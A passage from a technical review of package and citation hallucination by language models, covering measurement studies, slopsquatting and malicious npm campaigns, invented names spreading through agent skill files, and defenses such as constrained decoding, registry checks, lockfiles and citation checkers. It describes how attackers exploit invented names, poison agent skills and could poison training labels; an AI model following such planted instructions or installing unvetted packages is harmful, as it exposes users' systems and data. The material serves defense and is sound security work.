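Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of his paper, from November 2026, replaces all his earlier figures. For this version he checked each name against the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, using two methods each time. He still counted a name as invented if the package was registered after a model had named it.

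| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Share of answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

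Invented packages make up 3.6 to 5.0% of package mentions and appear in 2.2 to 3.4% of answers. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because 31.5% of its answers contained no usable code. If an agent writes 20 pieces of code for a project and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented package is between 35% and 50%.

Commercial models have improved little, if at all, since 2024. Churilov's rates lie between GPT-4 Turbo's and the 2024 commercial average, but he also removed false alarms that the older study may still contain. The largest group of false alarms was correct import lines whose names differ from the package names, like `tabula`. Together, his corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Leaving out import names is right for measuring what models invent, but it understates the risk in a pipeline where the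 installing agent guesses package names from import lines.

Churilov also concludes that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared among frontier models. He bases this on a single open model, DeepSeek V3.2, and warns that smaller open models may still invent names at the 2024 rates.

*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested one of those smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 Python requests. Its detector still flagged a package after a retry in 28.7% of cases. But about a third of the requests were designed to provoke invented package names, and on routine coding the rate was between 0 and 10%.

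Raj and Sahu also report that half of the 179 names their detector flagged were already on PyPI. They describe these as squats or low-quality lookalikes, but the detector probably flagged working code in many of these cases. The most common name was `pil`, with 36 of the 90 flags. The detector took names from import lines, and `PIL` is the correct import name for Pillow, a genuine imaging library.

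These rates don't measure how often a coding agent with a search tool would invent a package. The models Churilov tested couldn't look packages up, and he notes that letting them do so could eliminate the inventions. His prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the rates misleadingly low.

### Names that several models invent

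Churilov's five models had 104 invented package names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These were only about 5% of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but 42% of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). The invented names that users see most often are therefore largely ones that all five models produce.

Churilov suggests two reasons why the models make the same errors. They learn from similar public text, including tutorials and forum posts that often call a package by an informal name. They also extend naming conventions too far. For example, the Ember web framework has internal modules whose names look like those of npm packages, and all five models treated some of these as packages to install. Further training by one developer won't remove these errors from other developers' models.

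A developer might ask a second model to confirm that a package exists, but its agreement is weak evidence. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of real packages. If it also confirmed 1% of invented ones, its agreement would multiply the odds that a package exists by 95. If it confirmed 40% of invented ones, it would multiply them by only about 2.4. Churilov's results don't give the actual rate for invented packages, because a name counted as shared if each model produced it once in roughly 40,000 answers, possibly in response to different requests. But they do show that the models' errors aren't independent, as they would need to be for a second model's agreement to be strong evidence.

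The overlap also varies between pairs of models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 344 of 1,005 invented names, or 34%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro shared 17%. Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee a low overlap, since the pair that shared the most came from two companies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from Anthropic, shared only 18%.

When Llama 3.1 8B kept failing on a request, Raj and Sahu passed it to the larger Llama 3.3 70B, which also failed on 71 of 85 requests (84%). They conclude that the backup model should come from a different model family. But their figure counts failures on the same request, and the two models may have suggested different names. Any model would probably have failed on some of these requests.

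Names that many models invent are the most useful to an attacker, because one registration can reach the users of several companies' models. They are also hard to spot, since 54 of the 104 differ from a registered package's name by one character. Attackers can't register all of them, because four belong to a section of npm that only the Ember organisation can use, and PyPI's rules block some of the Python names.

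### Who registers the invented names

On 29 April 2026, Churilov sent his list of shared names to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. The next day he put it in a public code repository by mistake, and it stayed there until 7 November. He used the accident to test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them, and wrote down his method before checking the registries.

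By November, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%. The rate was almost the same for the shared names, which had become public (1 of 104), and for the rest, which had not (24 of 2,178). Churilov's main test compared the public names with names that exactly four models had invented, matched by length and by how often the models used them. None of the 87 public names in this test had an owner, while two of the 101 others did, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

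This doesn't show that publication is safe. The groups were so small that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%, so it could easily have missed a doubling or tripling. The list also attracted little attention, since people downloaded the archived copy only 20 times. Churilov had printed 13 of the names in earlier versions of his paper, where more people would have seen them. Somebody registered one of those 13, the only public name to be registered, but the package was empty.

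Churilov did not inspect 22 of the 24 packages registered under unpublished names, so those registrations remain unexplained. One of the other two was a placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. The other contained malware, and npm removed it. The malware case is the clearest evidence in his data that an invented name can become a malicious package, but it doesn't show that the attacker got the name from a model or that anybody installed the package.

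The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware before the tests began. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with its own placeholders, so anyone who follows the suggestion now gets a harmless package. PyPI had deleted the other ten. The models may have learned these names from text written while the packages were available, or made them up independently. Either way, removing a malicious package from a registry doesn't stop models from suggesting it.

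### A false name copied between agents' instructions

`react-codeshift` is the best-documented case of an invented package spreading through agents' files. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes it in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name appears to combine those of two real tools for updating old code, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

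Eriksen traced the name to a single change, made to a public repository on 17 October 2025, that added 47 "skills" written by a language model. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. At least two of the skills included an instruction to run `react-codeshift` with npx, a tool that downloads a package if it isn't already on the computer and then runs it.

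Other users copied the files, and nobody seems to have checked whether the package existed. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name himself, it appeared in 237 repositories. About 100 were direct copies that kept the file in its original place, and one user had put the file in more than 30 repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and someone else had changed the command to use a different package runner but kept the false name.

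An agent searching GitHub for evidence that `react-codeshift` was real would have found 237 repositories that mentioned it, but all of those mentions came from one invented name. The copied instructions are also a kind of handoff, though the agent that wrote them never exchanged messages with the agents that read them.

Eriksen's package was an empty placeholder, so it did no harm. It had about 74 downloads on its first day, then one to four a day for the next five days. Eriksen says security scanners and registry copies normally download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day and then stop. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but download counts don't show who ran a command, and a dozen downloads could also have come from people trying the instructions.

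Another harmless test showed that people will install a package nobody has vetted. The researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under a name that models had invented for a tool from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages* reports that the package received more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months and that Alibaba included it in the installation instructions for one of its research projects.

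In a larger test, described in *npx Confusion*, Eriksen registered 128 unclaimed package names that he had found in software documentation and scripts. He recorded 121,539 downloads in about seven months, 79% of them from three names that were short forms of real tools' names. He doesn't trace any of the 128 names to a language model, but the result shows how often people and automated systems run commands for packages that nobody has registered, whoever wrote the commands.

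The npx prompt for permission to install a package shows the package's name and version but not its publisher or publication date. Eriksen says most people simply type "y". An agent that can approve its own commands gets no more information than they do.

### Malicious packages with plausible names

Security companies have also attributed real campaigns to slopsquatting, but with less evidence that the names came from models. In October 2025, Koi Security reported 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, and called the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages contained only a harmless greeting, but each listed a dependency at an outside web address, from which npm fetched code that collected data about the user's computer and software projects.

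Koi Security says the publisher chose names that AI assistants might suggest, such as `unused-imports`, a shortened form of `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`. Koi also says some victims installed the packages on an assistant's advice, but it shows no model output containing the names, and a person could also leave off the first part of a long name.

In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) found 88 more packages published between November 2025 and February 2026. They too describe the names as slopsquatting, but explain some as attempts to catch developers who leave out a prefix, which is a human mistake.

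Whether PhantomRaven was an attack is disputed. In March 2026 the publisher told Misal and Raj that the packages were security research, meant to show companies that they were vulnerable. By then the publisher had replaced the data-collecting code on one server with another harmless greeting. Misal and Raj softened their wording and noted that the code did not appear to have taken any passwords or access keys, although Koi Security had reported that it was stealing them. But they also noted that the packages collected far more than a test would need and that nothing in them mentioned research. Whatever its purpose, the campaign differs from Eriksen's empty placeholders because it collected data from users without their consent.

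OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* lists 788 packages from a malicious campaign in August 2026. The packages download a program that steals data and controls the victim's computer. The malware starts when a program imports one of the packages, so npm's new default of blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

Despite its title, OpenSourceMalware's report says only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* says the attacker combined a few recurring terms with other words, apparently using automation. Neither report shows that a model had recommended any of the names. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can add hundreds of plausibly named packages to a registry, but not that they reached victims through names that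 models invented.

### Other invented components

Models invent other software components that a program may fetch and run. Li and Gao gave four GPT and Llama models 439,138 prompts and found made-up web domains, GitHub accounts, package versions and plugins for continuous integration (the automatic building and testing of software after each change). Most of the plugins the models recommended did not exist. The models invented more components when a prompt explicitly asked for a recommendation than when it asked only for code.

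Anyone can register many of these names. If a web page loads a script from an invented domain, whoever buys that domain can decide what code the page's visitors run. This makes an invented download link riskier than an invented link in a report, where the reader would usually get an error. A false address on a real company's site is less dangerous, because a stranger can't normally publish there.

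*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) extends the idea to code repositories and agent skills, under the name "HalluSquatting". In a demonstration, the researchers ran their own code through popular AI assistants, according to Kovacs (2026) in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*. The demonstration also showed that registering the correct name doesn't fully protect a skill. Some assistants find skills by searching their descriptions, so a malicious skill under another name can appear above the genuine one.

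## Stopping an invented package name before installation

Looking up a package name before installing it can catch an invented one, but the result depends on when the lookup happens. On the day the company's coding agent lists the charting package it invented, PyPI returns a 404 error for the name, and a checker can reject it. Three months later, an attacker registers the name and uploads a package with a sensible description. The same query now returns code 200, for "found", with a version number and a summary about charts, so a checker that tests only whether the name exists will approve it.

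*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* calls a registry lookup "structurally blind" to an invented package once someone has registered its name. The unpublished invented names that were registered during Churilov's study took a median of 89 days to gain an owner, and the fastest took 13.

It also helps to compare dates, as Churilov did. If the package was created after the list, the coding agent can't have been referring to it. Churilov also treated any error other than a 404 as "unknown", which is worth copying because a timeout isn't evidence that a package doesn't exist.

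### Limiting the names a model can write

An invented package name can be stopped earliest while the model is still writing it. A language model scores every possible next token and then picks one according to the scores. *PackMonitor* intervenes between these two steps. It relies on a registry's package names forming a finite list, unlike true statements in general. In its tests, the list held 706,618 names from PyPI.

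A parser follows the model's output and does nothing until it finds `pip install` in a block of code. From there to the end of the line, the program tracks the letters written so far and works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a name on the list. Every other token gets a score of minus infinity, so the probability of a token v becomes

p(v) = exp(ℓ_v) / Σ exp(ℓ_u) if v is in A, and 0 otherwise

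Here ℓ_v is the model's original score for v, and the sum covers every token u in A. For example, once the model has written `matplot`, it may add `lib`, because `matplotlib` is on the list, but it may not add letters that lead to no listed name. It may add a space or line break, which would end the name, only when the name is complete. To save time, the program converts the list in advance into a map of permitted next letters. Building the map for about 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, and loading it takes less than a tenth of a second.

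Without the monitor, between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages that five small open models recommended did not exist. The monitor reduced that share to zero for all five models, as its design guarantees. Answers took between 0.06 and 0.58 seconds longer on average.

The models' scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, did not change. But these exercises seldom require an install command, so the monitor would rarely have intervened, and the unchanged scores are weak evidence that models choose suitable packages when it does. A model that can't finish an invented name has to write a listed one, and with 700,000 to choose from, the closest match may be an unrelated package that starts with the same letters.

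The guarantee also depends on what the list contains. An old list stops the model from recommending newer packages and may still contain names that the registry has deleted. *PackMonitor* recommends regular updates, but an update also adds any packages that attackers have registered in the meantime, and the monitor would then let the model write the charting name like any other. The paper did not test a hostile entry, but this outcome follows from the algorithm. A company would get more protection by loading its own list of approved packages, which the design allows.

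The tested version would have no effect in the company's pipeline, because it covers only `pip install` commands in chat answers and the coding agent passes on a dependency file. The method also needs the model's token scores, so a company that uses a hosted model depends on the provider to run the method.

### Retrieval and self-checking

Other methods make invented names less likely without ruling them out. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such methods on eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models received 1,000 requests for package recommendations in each of four programming languages.

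Three of the methods lowered the average rate of invented packages the most. With retrieval, a program searches the registry for relevant packages and adds five to the prompt. With self-checking, the model reviews and revises its answer up to five times. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of choosing partly at random. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged over the eight models.

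| Language | No defence | Retrieval | Self-checking | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 19.0% | 19.4% |
| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 31.9% | 30.3% |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| All four | 29.7% | 18.1% | 25.6% | 25.6% |

Retrieval did best overall but made seven of the eight models worse in JavaScript. Djire and colleagues suspect the npm search index or its settings caused this, so a developer should test retrieval separately for each language. These small models invent names far more often than the ones Churilov tested, and the gains may not carry over to larger models.

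An invented package name is harder for a model to reject when it comes in another agent's dependency list, because the name is already in the prompt. Djire and colleagues tested something close to this by telling models to install and use packages that did not exist. Mistral 7B was the most reliable model on ordinary requests, with an average hallucination rate of 16.1%, but its rate rose to between 46.6% and 76.6%, depending on the programming language, when the prompt contained false names. Either retrieval or self-checking gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language, but that rate was often still high. For Llama 3.1 8B in Python, self-checking cut the rate from 71.4% to 32.5%.

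Raj and Sahu got a better result from the same Llama model. Across ten requests for made-up packages, it proposed a package under the requested name only once. But ten requests are too few to outweigh a thousand per language, so a developer still shouldn't count on the second agent to question the list.

None of these methods recognises a hostile package. Retrieval may even promote one, since the attacker writes the description that the program searches.

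### Classifiers that examine the package record

Once the attacker has registered the charting package's name, a checker has to judge the package itself. Classifiers do this using the name and the registry's record, which can show the package's age, number of releases, publisher and any link to source code.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier on ten such features. Two of them, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link, provided 82% of its signal. A one-line rule that used only those two worked just as well, with an average F1 score of 0.99 against 0.98 for the classifier. The F1 score combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of invented names caught.

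These scores don't show how well either would stop an attacker. The test set for each model contained only 2 to 12 invented names. A name with no package has no maintainers and no link, so the rule gets those cases right automatically. An attacker could add a GitHub link to a package's record in a minute. Raj and Sahu acknowledge that they did not test faked records.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* gives each flag a probability that the package is invented, instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets about 0.98, while a recently registered package with an empty author field gets 0.30. In 1,734 pieces of code from six models, the registry lookup alone caught 88.1% of the invented names, and 95.6% of its flags were correct. Adding the package records lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5% and didn't change the share of invented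 names caught.

That comparison is biased against the records because the study counted a name as invented only if PyPI had no such package, so every extra flag on a registered package was an error by definition. There were ten such flags, all on two young packages that may well be legitimate. The value of 0.30 is the researchers' judgement, not a measured rate, but a graded result is still useful. The paper gives the example of sending anything above 0.20 to a person and blocking anything above 0.90.

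Real attacks provide better evidence. *ConfuGuard* (2025) describes a detector that uses package records to find deceptively named packages. The detector identified 301 confirmed attacks in its first three months of use and took 6.8 seconds per package, which is fast enough to run before installation. The count doesn't show how many attacks it missed, and many of the 301 probably imitated real packages instead of using names that models had invented.

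#### Import names and built-in modules

Checkers also make mistakes when a package's import name differs from its installation name. On the ordinary programming tasks in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, every name that looked invented was a correct import, such as `cv2`, which programmers install as `opencv-python`. A table of these pairs removes the false alarms, but if a checker approves `cv2` because it is in the table, before running its other checks, the installer may fetch whatever a stranger has registered as `cv2`.

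Raj and Sahu therefore consult their table only when PyPI has no package under the import name. This causes more false alarms, including the ones for `pil`. PyPI has a package of that name, so the detector never reached the table's entry for Pillow. A simpler solution is for the coding agent to list installation names separately from import names, so that the checker can test the exact text the installer will receive.

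Modules that come with the language, such as Python's `math`, need an exception because they are not on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting them as invented overstated the rates of invented names in Python by up to 9.4 percentage points.

### Controls at installation

An approved list is the strongest control at this stage because it works no matter who has registered the name. The installer can fetch only packages that someone at the company has approved, and the charting package isn't one of them. The list fails if someone approves the attacker's package by mistake, and it delays programmers whenever they need a new package.

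A lockfile records the exact version of each package a project uses, often with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents. If a downloaded file has a different fingerprint, the installer stops. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack, shown by researchers at SafeDep in January 2026, that a lockfile would prevent. A script names a dependency without fixing its version, and when somebody reviews the script, the package is harmless or does not exist. An attacker could later publish a malicious version, and the next run would install it even though the script had not changed.

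But a lockfile does not protect the first installation. If the second agent creates the lockfile after the attacker has registered the charting package's name, the file records the attacker's version and fingerprint, and every later installation from it uses the attacker's package.

A minimum package age, or cooldown, delays the installation of new releases. GitHub's update tool Dependabot has offered one since July 2025, and several package managers have similar settings, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026). The delay gives researchers time to find malware before most projects install it. Cooldowns are less effective against invented names because an attacker who registers one can leave the package to age for months, whereas an attacker who takes over a popular package has to act before anyone notices. Dependabot updates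 packages that a project already uses, so the package manager has to apply the cooldown for it to cover first installations. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, points out that cooldowns also keep projects on outdated versions for days longer, including versions with known flaws.

Isolated installation limits the damage when a bad package gets through. The second agent installs the package in a sealed-off environment with no passwords, no sick-leave records and no network access beyond the registry. The attacker's code may still run, but it has little to steal. Some malware starts only when a program imports the package, so the test run must happen there too. But isolation only postpones the decision to trust the package, because the charting program will eventually need the sick-leave records.

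A person can also stop the attacker's package if the approval request shows more than a name and version number. The request should include the package's creation date, its publisher, a link to its source code and the reason the program needs it. Asking only about packages new to the project keeps the requests few enough for someone to read.

### When the registry supplies the training labels

Developers can also use a registry to train a model not to invent names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, had a model write package recommendations and labelled each name by looking it up in a saved copy of PyPI's list. They then adjusted the model to reduce

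L = 1.00 × L_real + 1.25 × L_invented + 1.00 × L_other

Reducing the first term makes real package names more likely, and reducing the second makes invented ones less likely. The third term applies to the rest of the text and keeps the model's other behaviour close to what it was.

Invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6% of recommendations in a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss in its average coding score. In a 16-billion-parameter model, they fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the average coding score dropped by about four points. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

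The method fails if an attacker registers an invented name before the developer copies the list. The charting name would then move from the second term to the first, and training would make the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this "oracle poisoning" and warn that the training process would not reveal it. It should be rare for now, since few of Churilov's invented names were later registered.

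An older copy of the list would still label a malicious package's name as real if PyPI carried the package when the copy was made. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend a copy audited for hostile registrations.

The same problem can distort measurements of how often models invent package names. If researchers look names up months after a model wrote them, they will mistake any invented names registered since then for real ones. The model's score would then improve each time an attacker registered a name it had invented. Churilov's comparison of dates prevents this.

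### Deciding what to do with a dependency list

The second agent in the company's pipeline can apply most of these checks without knowing anything about charts. The table below is a proposal based on the evidence above. For each package name, the agent works down the rows and stops at the first that fits. "Hold" means it installs nothing until a person or a further check has settled the question.

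After rejecting a name, the agent should ask what the package was for and look for an approved one that does the job. Asking the same model to try again is less reliable. In Raj and Sahu's tests, a retry fixed only 28 of 114 flagged answers.

| What the agent finds | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A malware record for the package, or a placeholder that the registry put in its place | Reject | The package is dangerous, or it no longer contains working code. |
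| A version and hash that match the project's lockfile | Accept | The project already uses this exact file. |
| A name on the company's approved list | Accept, and add the version and hash to the lockfile | Somebody has vetted the package, and the lockfile will reveal later changes. |
| A module that comes with the programming language | Accept, but install nothing | The program already has it, and a package with the same name could be a stranger's. |
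| A known import name, such as `cv2` | Hold | The agent should substitute the installation name and start again. |
| A timeout, or any error except 404 | Hold | The package may or may not exist. |
| A 404 error | Reject, and delete the name from the list | There is nothing to install today, and an attacker could register the name tomorrow. |
| A package created after the coding agent wrote the list | Reject | The coding agent can't have meant a package that did not exist. |
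| A young package with few releases or no named author | Hold for a person | Attackers' packages often look like this, but so do honest new projects. |
| Any other registered package | Hold for a person | A long history makes an attack less likely but doesn't show that the package is safe or suits the task. |

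## Checking that a reference exists, matches and supports the claim

A registry look-up can catch the company's invented charting package, and a similar look-up would have shown that the DOI for Hallworth and Iyer's paper was unregistered. A citation needs more checking than a package name because it implies that the work exists, matches its description, and supports the sentence citing it. A reference can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

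| Check | Input | Test | Possible results | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | An identifier or, failing that, a title | Look it up in a registry, or open the address | Found, not found, undecided | Rejecting real works that an index lacks or a site blocks; accepting error pages that look live |
| Match | The citation and the registry's record | Compare title, authors, year and venue | Same work, same work with wrong details, different work | Rejecting preprints later published in a journal, or authors cited by a nickname |
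| Support | The claim and the text of the source | Find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim | Supported, partly supported, contradicted, not mentioned, unreadable | Missing the passage; accepting a passage that is merely on the same subject |

A program can easily check whether every reference exists and whether its details match, because both checks need only public records. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a person or model to read the source's text.

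### Existence

A successful look-up proves more for some kinds of identifier than for others. The end of a DOI is arbitrary, so an invented DOI usually matches no record. PubMed assigns its record numbers in sequence and has used tens of millions of them, so an invented eight-digit number often belongs to a real paper. arXiv also numbers its preprints in sequence, starting again each month. Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), cited by Rao and colleagues, got five references on a medical topic from ChatGPT. None of the titles existed, but the PubMed numbers opened unrelated papers, so they would have passed an existence check.

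If a reference has no identifier, the checker has to search for its title, and a failed search may only mean that the index is incomplete. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of 2,526 citation entries, language models with access to several databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match. When the researchers applied that rule mechanically to three databases, it flagged 73% of the genuine references, while a rule that required the databases to agree flagged 5%.

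Ordinary gaps in coverage could produce a difference this large. Suppose each of three databases independently lacks 35% of genuine works. At least one will then lack a given work 1 − 0.65³ = 73% of the time, but all three will lack it only 0.35³ = 4% of the time.

Requiring agreement shouldn't let many wholly invented papers through, because reliable databases don't list them. But a database can list an invented paper if it creates entries from other papers' reference lists, as Google Scholar may do, so a checker should ignore entries with no underlying document.

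Checking a reference requires a search because a model's memory isn't reliable enough. In *HALLMARK*, on 448 entries from 2024 and 2025, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine papers that were too new for the models to have learned, compared with 89% for the other models.

### What identifiers, archived copies and hashes guarantee

A successful look-up today doesn't guarantee that a later reader will find the same text. A DOI's registrant agrees to keep its record current, but the link can break if they don't. Even if the link works, the text may have changed, because a publisher can correct an article without changing its DOI. An arXiv number without a version suffix opens the latest version, which may differ from the one an upstream agent read.

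An ordinary URL comes with no such commitment. Zittrain and colleagues (2014), cited by Rao and colleagues, found that over 70% of the URLs in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the content originally cited. Some of those URLs may still open a page, so a check for dead links would miss them.

An archived copy of a web page preserves what the server returned on a particular date. It can show that the page existed and what it contained, even if the owner has since deleted or rewritten it. But archives copy only part of the web, and they sometimes save an error page instead of the real page.

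A content hash, like the ones in a lockfile, shows whether two files are identical. If the searcher and the analyst compute the same hash, they have the same text. The hash doesn't show where to find the file, and it is no evidence that the contents are true. Any change to the file also changes the hash. A web page that displays today's date gets a new hash every day, so an agent should save the text it read and hash the saved copy.

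These methods work best together because the DOI leads to the work, the archived copy preserves the version the agent read, and the hash reveals any later change to that copy. However, all three can be correct even if the source has nothing to do with the claim.

### An experiment with a link checker

Rao and colleagues built a short program, urlhealth, that requests a web address and gives it one of four labels. An address that opens is "live". When an address returns a 404 error, the program uses the Wayback Machine to tell "dead" links from "likely hallucinated" ones. Everything else, including blocked visits and timeouts, is "unknown".

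They gave three models the program as a tool and asked each one 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The models could check their links, replace the bad ones and check again. The table compares the links from before and after the models had the tool.

| Model | Not resolving before | Not resolving after | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
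| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The tool almost certainly helped, but these drops may overstate its effect. The "before" links probably came from the lists of pages the search tools returned, as in the main ExpertQA test, while the "after" links are those the models chose to cite. GPT-5.1 averaged 46.4 links per question in the main test and 11.1 with the checker, so some of its improvement could come from citing fewer pages.

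Rao and colleagues also did a second count, using every address the models proposed. Of these, 2.4% of GPT-5.1's, 0.7% of Gemini's and 0.5% of Claude's were dead and likely hallucinated. The figures are slightly higher than in the first count for GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and slightly lower for Claude. The models may have dropped some of these addresses before finishing their answers, which could explain the higher figures but not Claude's lower one. Few bad links remained by either count.

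Most of the undecided links are real. Rao and colleagues used a full browser to open 600 links that urlhealth had labelled "unknown". Of these, 32% were ordinary live pages, 57% were on working sites that blocked the visit or asked for payment, and 11% were dead. A pipeline that deleted every undecided link would delete about eight real pages for each dead one. But a program can't read many of the real pages to check whether they support the claim. Among Claude's undecided links, 72% were blocked, which suggests that a program can't read about one in seven of the pages Claude cites.

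A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker much less effectively. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were not live, and 48 hallucinated addresses remained after as many as 14 rounds of correction. The model ran the check and then proposed the same flagged addresses again. A developer can keep such addresses out of the final answers with ordinary code that records each rejected address and removes it even if the model proposes it again.

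### Match

Once an identifier resolves, the checker compares each field of the citation with the record it opened, ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters, punctuation and abbreviated journal names. If both the title and the authors differ, the identifier belongs to another work, and the checker should treat the cited work as not found until a title search finds it. If only the year or a co-author differs, the work is probably real and the citation needs correcting.

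An overall similarity score can hide the difference between an invented author list and a single misspelt name. A citation with either error would score highly if its title, journal and year were correct.

Strict matching also creates problems. A preprint and its journal version are the same work but can have different DOIs, years and venues. An author may appear as "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another. In a pilot test of about 200 citations, Misra and Udandarao found that exact look-up caught about 65% of hallucinated references. Looser matching raised that to about 75% but produced some false alarms over papers with similar titles and authors.

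When the cited work is real, a program can repair the citation from the registry's record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3% after models revised them against authoritative records. A pipeline could avoid more of these errors by copying the record directly instead of having a model retype it.

### CiteAudit and CiteTracer

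Two systems from 2026 automate the existence and match checks for whole reference lists. CiteAudit, which Shi and colleagues first released in February, divides the work among five agents. The first reads the references from a PDF. The second looks for each one in a memory of references that have already passed. If it isn't there, the third searches the web and opens the top results, and the fourth judges whether the citation agrees with them. If the case remains unresolved, the fifth searches scholarly sources such as Google Scholar and publishers' pages, and the fourth judges again.

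CiteAudit accepts a reference immediately if its similarity to one stored in memory exceeds 0.92, where 1 means identical. The score measures closeness in overall meaning, so CiteAudit could accept a citation with one wrong author without comparing the names.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, May 2026) describes CiteTracer, which checks references. It searches its memory, then any link in the citation, then eight scholarly databases, and finally the open web. After each stage, it compares the citation's fields with those of any candidate it found, including candidates from memory, and stops once it has confirmed the reference. Fixed rules decide the easy cases. Language models judge the rest, using separate instructions for real, uncertain and hallucinated references.

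The most useful difference for a pipeline is that CiteTracer can label a reference "uncertain". It uses this label for nicknames, for blog posts and other non-academic sources, and for details such as page numbers that no database records. When Li and colleagues replaced the separate judges with a single general one, the system's F1 score on uncertain references fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

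| | CiteAudit | CiteTracer |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test set | 3,586 real and 2,500 altered references | 1,023 real, 271 uncertain and 1,156 altered references |
| Accuracy on that set | 96.6% | 97.6% from BibTeX files, 96.1% from PDFs |
| Altered references caught | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| Real references wrongly called fake | 3.8% | 3.3% from BibTeX files, 6.8% from PDFs |
| References from actual manuscripts | 2,889 real and 467 faulty | 957 faulty |
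| Faulty ones caught | 95.1% | 97.1% |
| Real ones wrongly called fake | 5.2% | No real references in this set |

These scores don't show which system is better, because each group built its own test sets and neither tested the other's system. GPTZero's checker is the only one both groups tested. It caught 72% of the altered references in CiteAudit's synthetic set and 67% in CiteTracer's, so the altered references may be about equally hard to catch in both. It wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in CiteAudit's set and 37% in CiteTracer's, which suggests CiteTracer's real references were harder to confirm.

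CiteAudit provides better evidence than CiteTracer on false alarms in practice. Of the 593 references it flagged in actual manuscripts, 149, or one in four, were genuine. CiteTracer's 957 manuscript references came from submissions that conference chairs had rejected for fabricated citations, so they show that the system can find fabrications people have already found, but not how often it would wrongly flag an honest author's references. Li and colleagues advise checking every flag by hand before making any editorial decision.

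Synthetic tests can also greatly understate false alarms. In Shi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the synthetic set but 1,379 of the 2,889 from actual manuscripts (48%). The synthetic set's real references came from clean database entries, while references in manuscripts have missing fields and odd formats. A company should therefore test a checker on its own agents' references, including many it knows are genuine.

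### Why "not found" should not mean deletion

Even an accurate checker produces many false alarms when most references are real. Suppose a report has 40 references, of which two are fabricated, and a checker catches 95% of fabrications and wrongly flags 3% of genuine works. On average it will raise

2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms and 38 × 0.03 = 1.14 false ones

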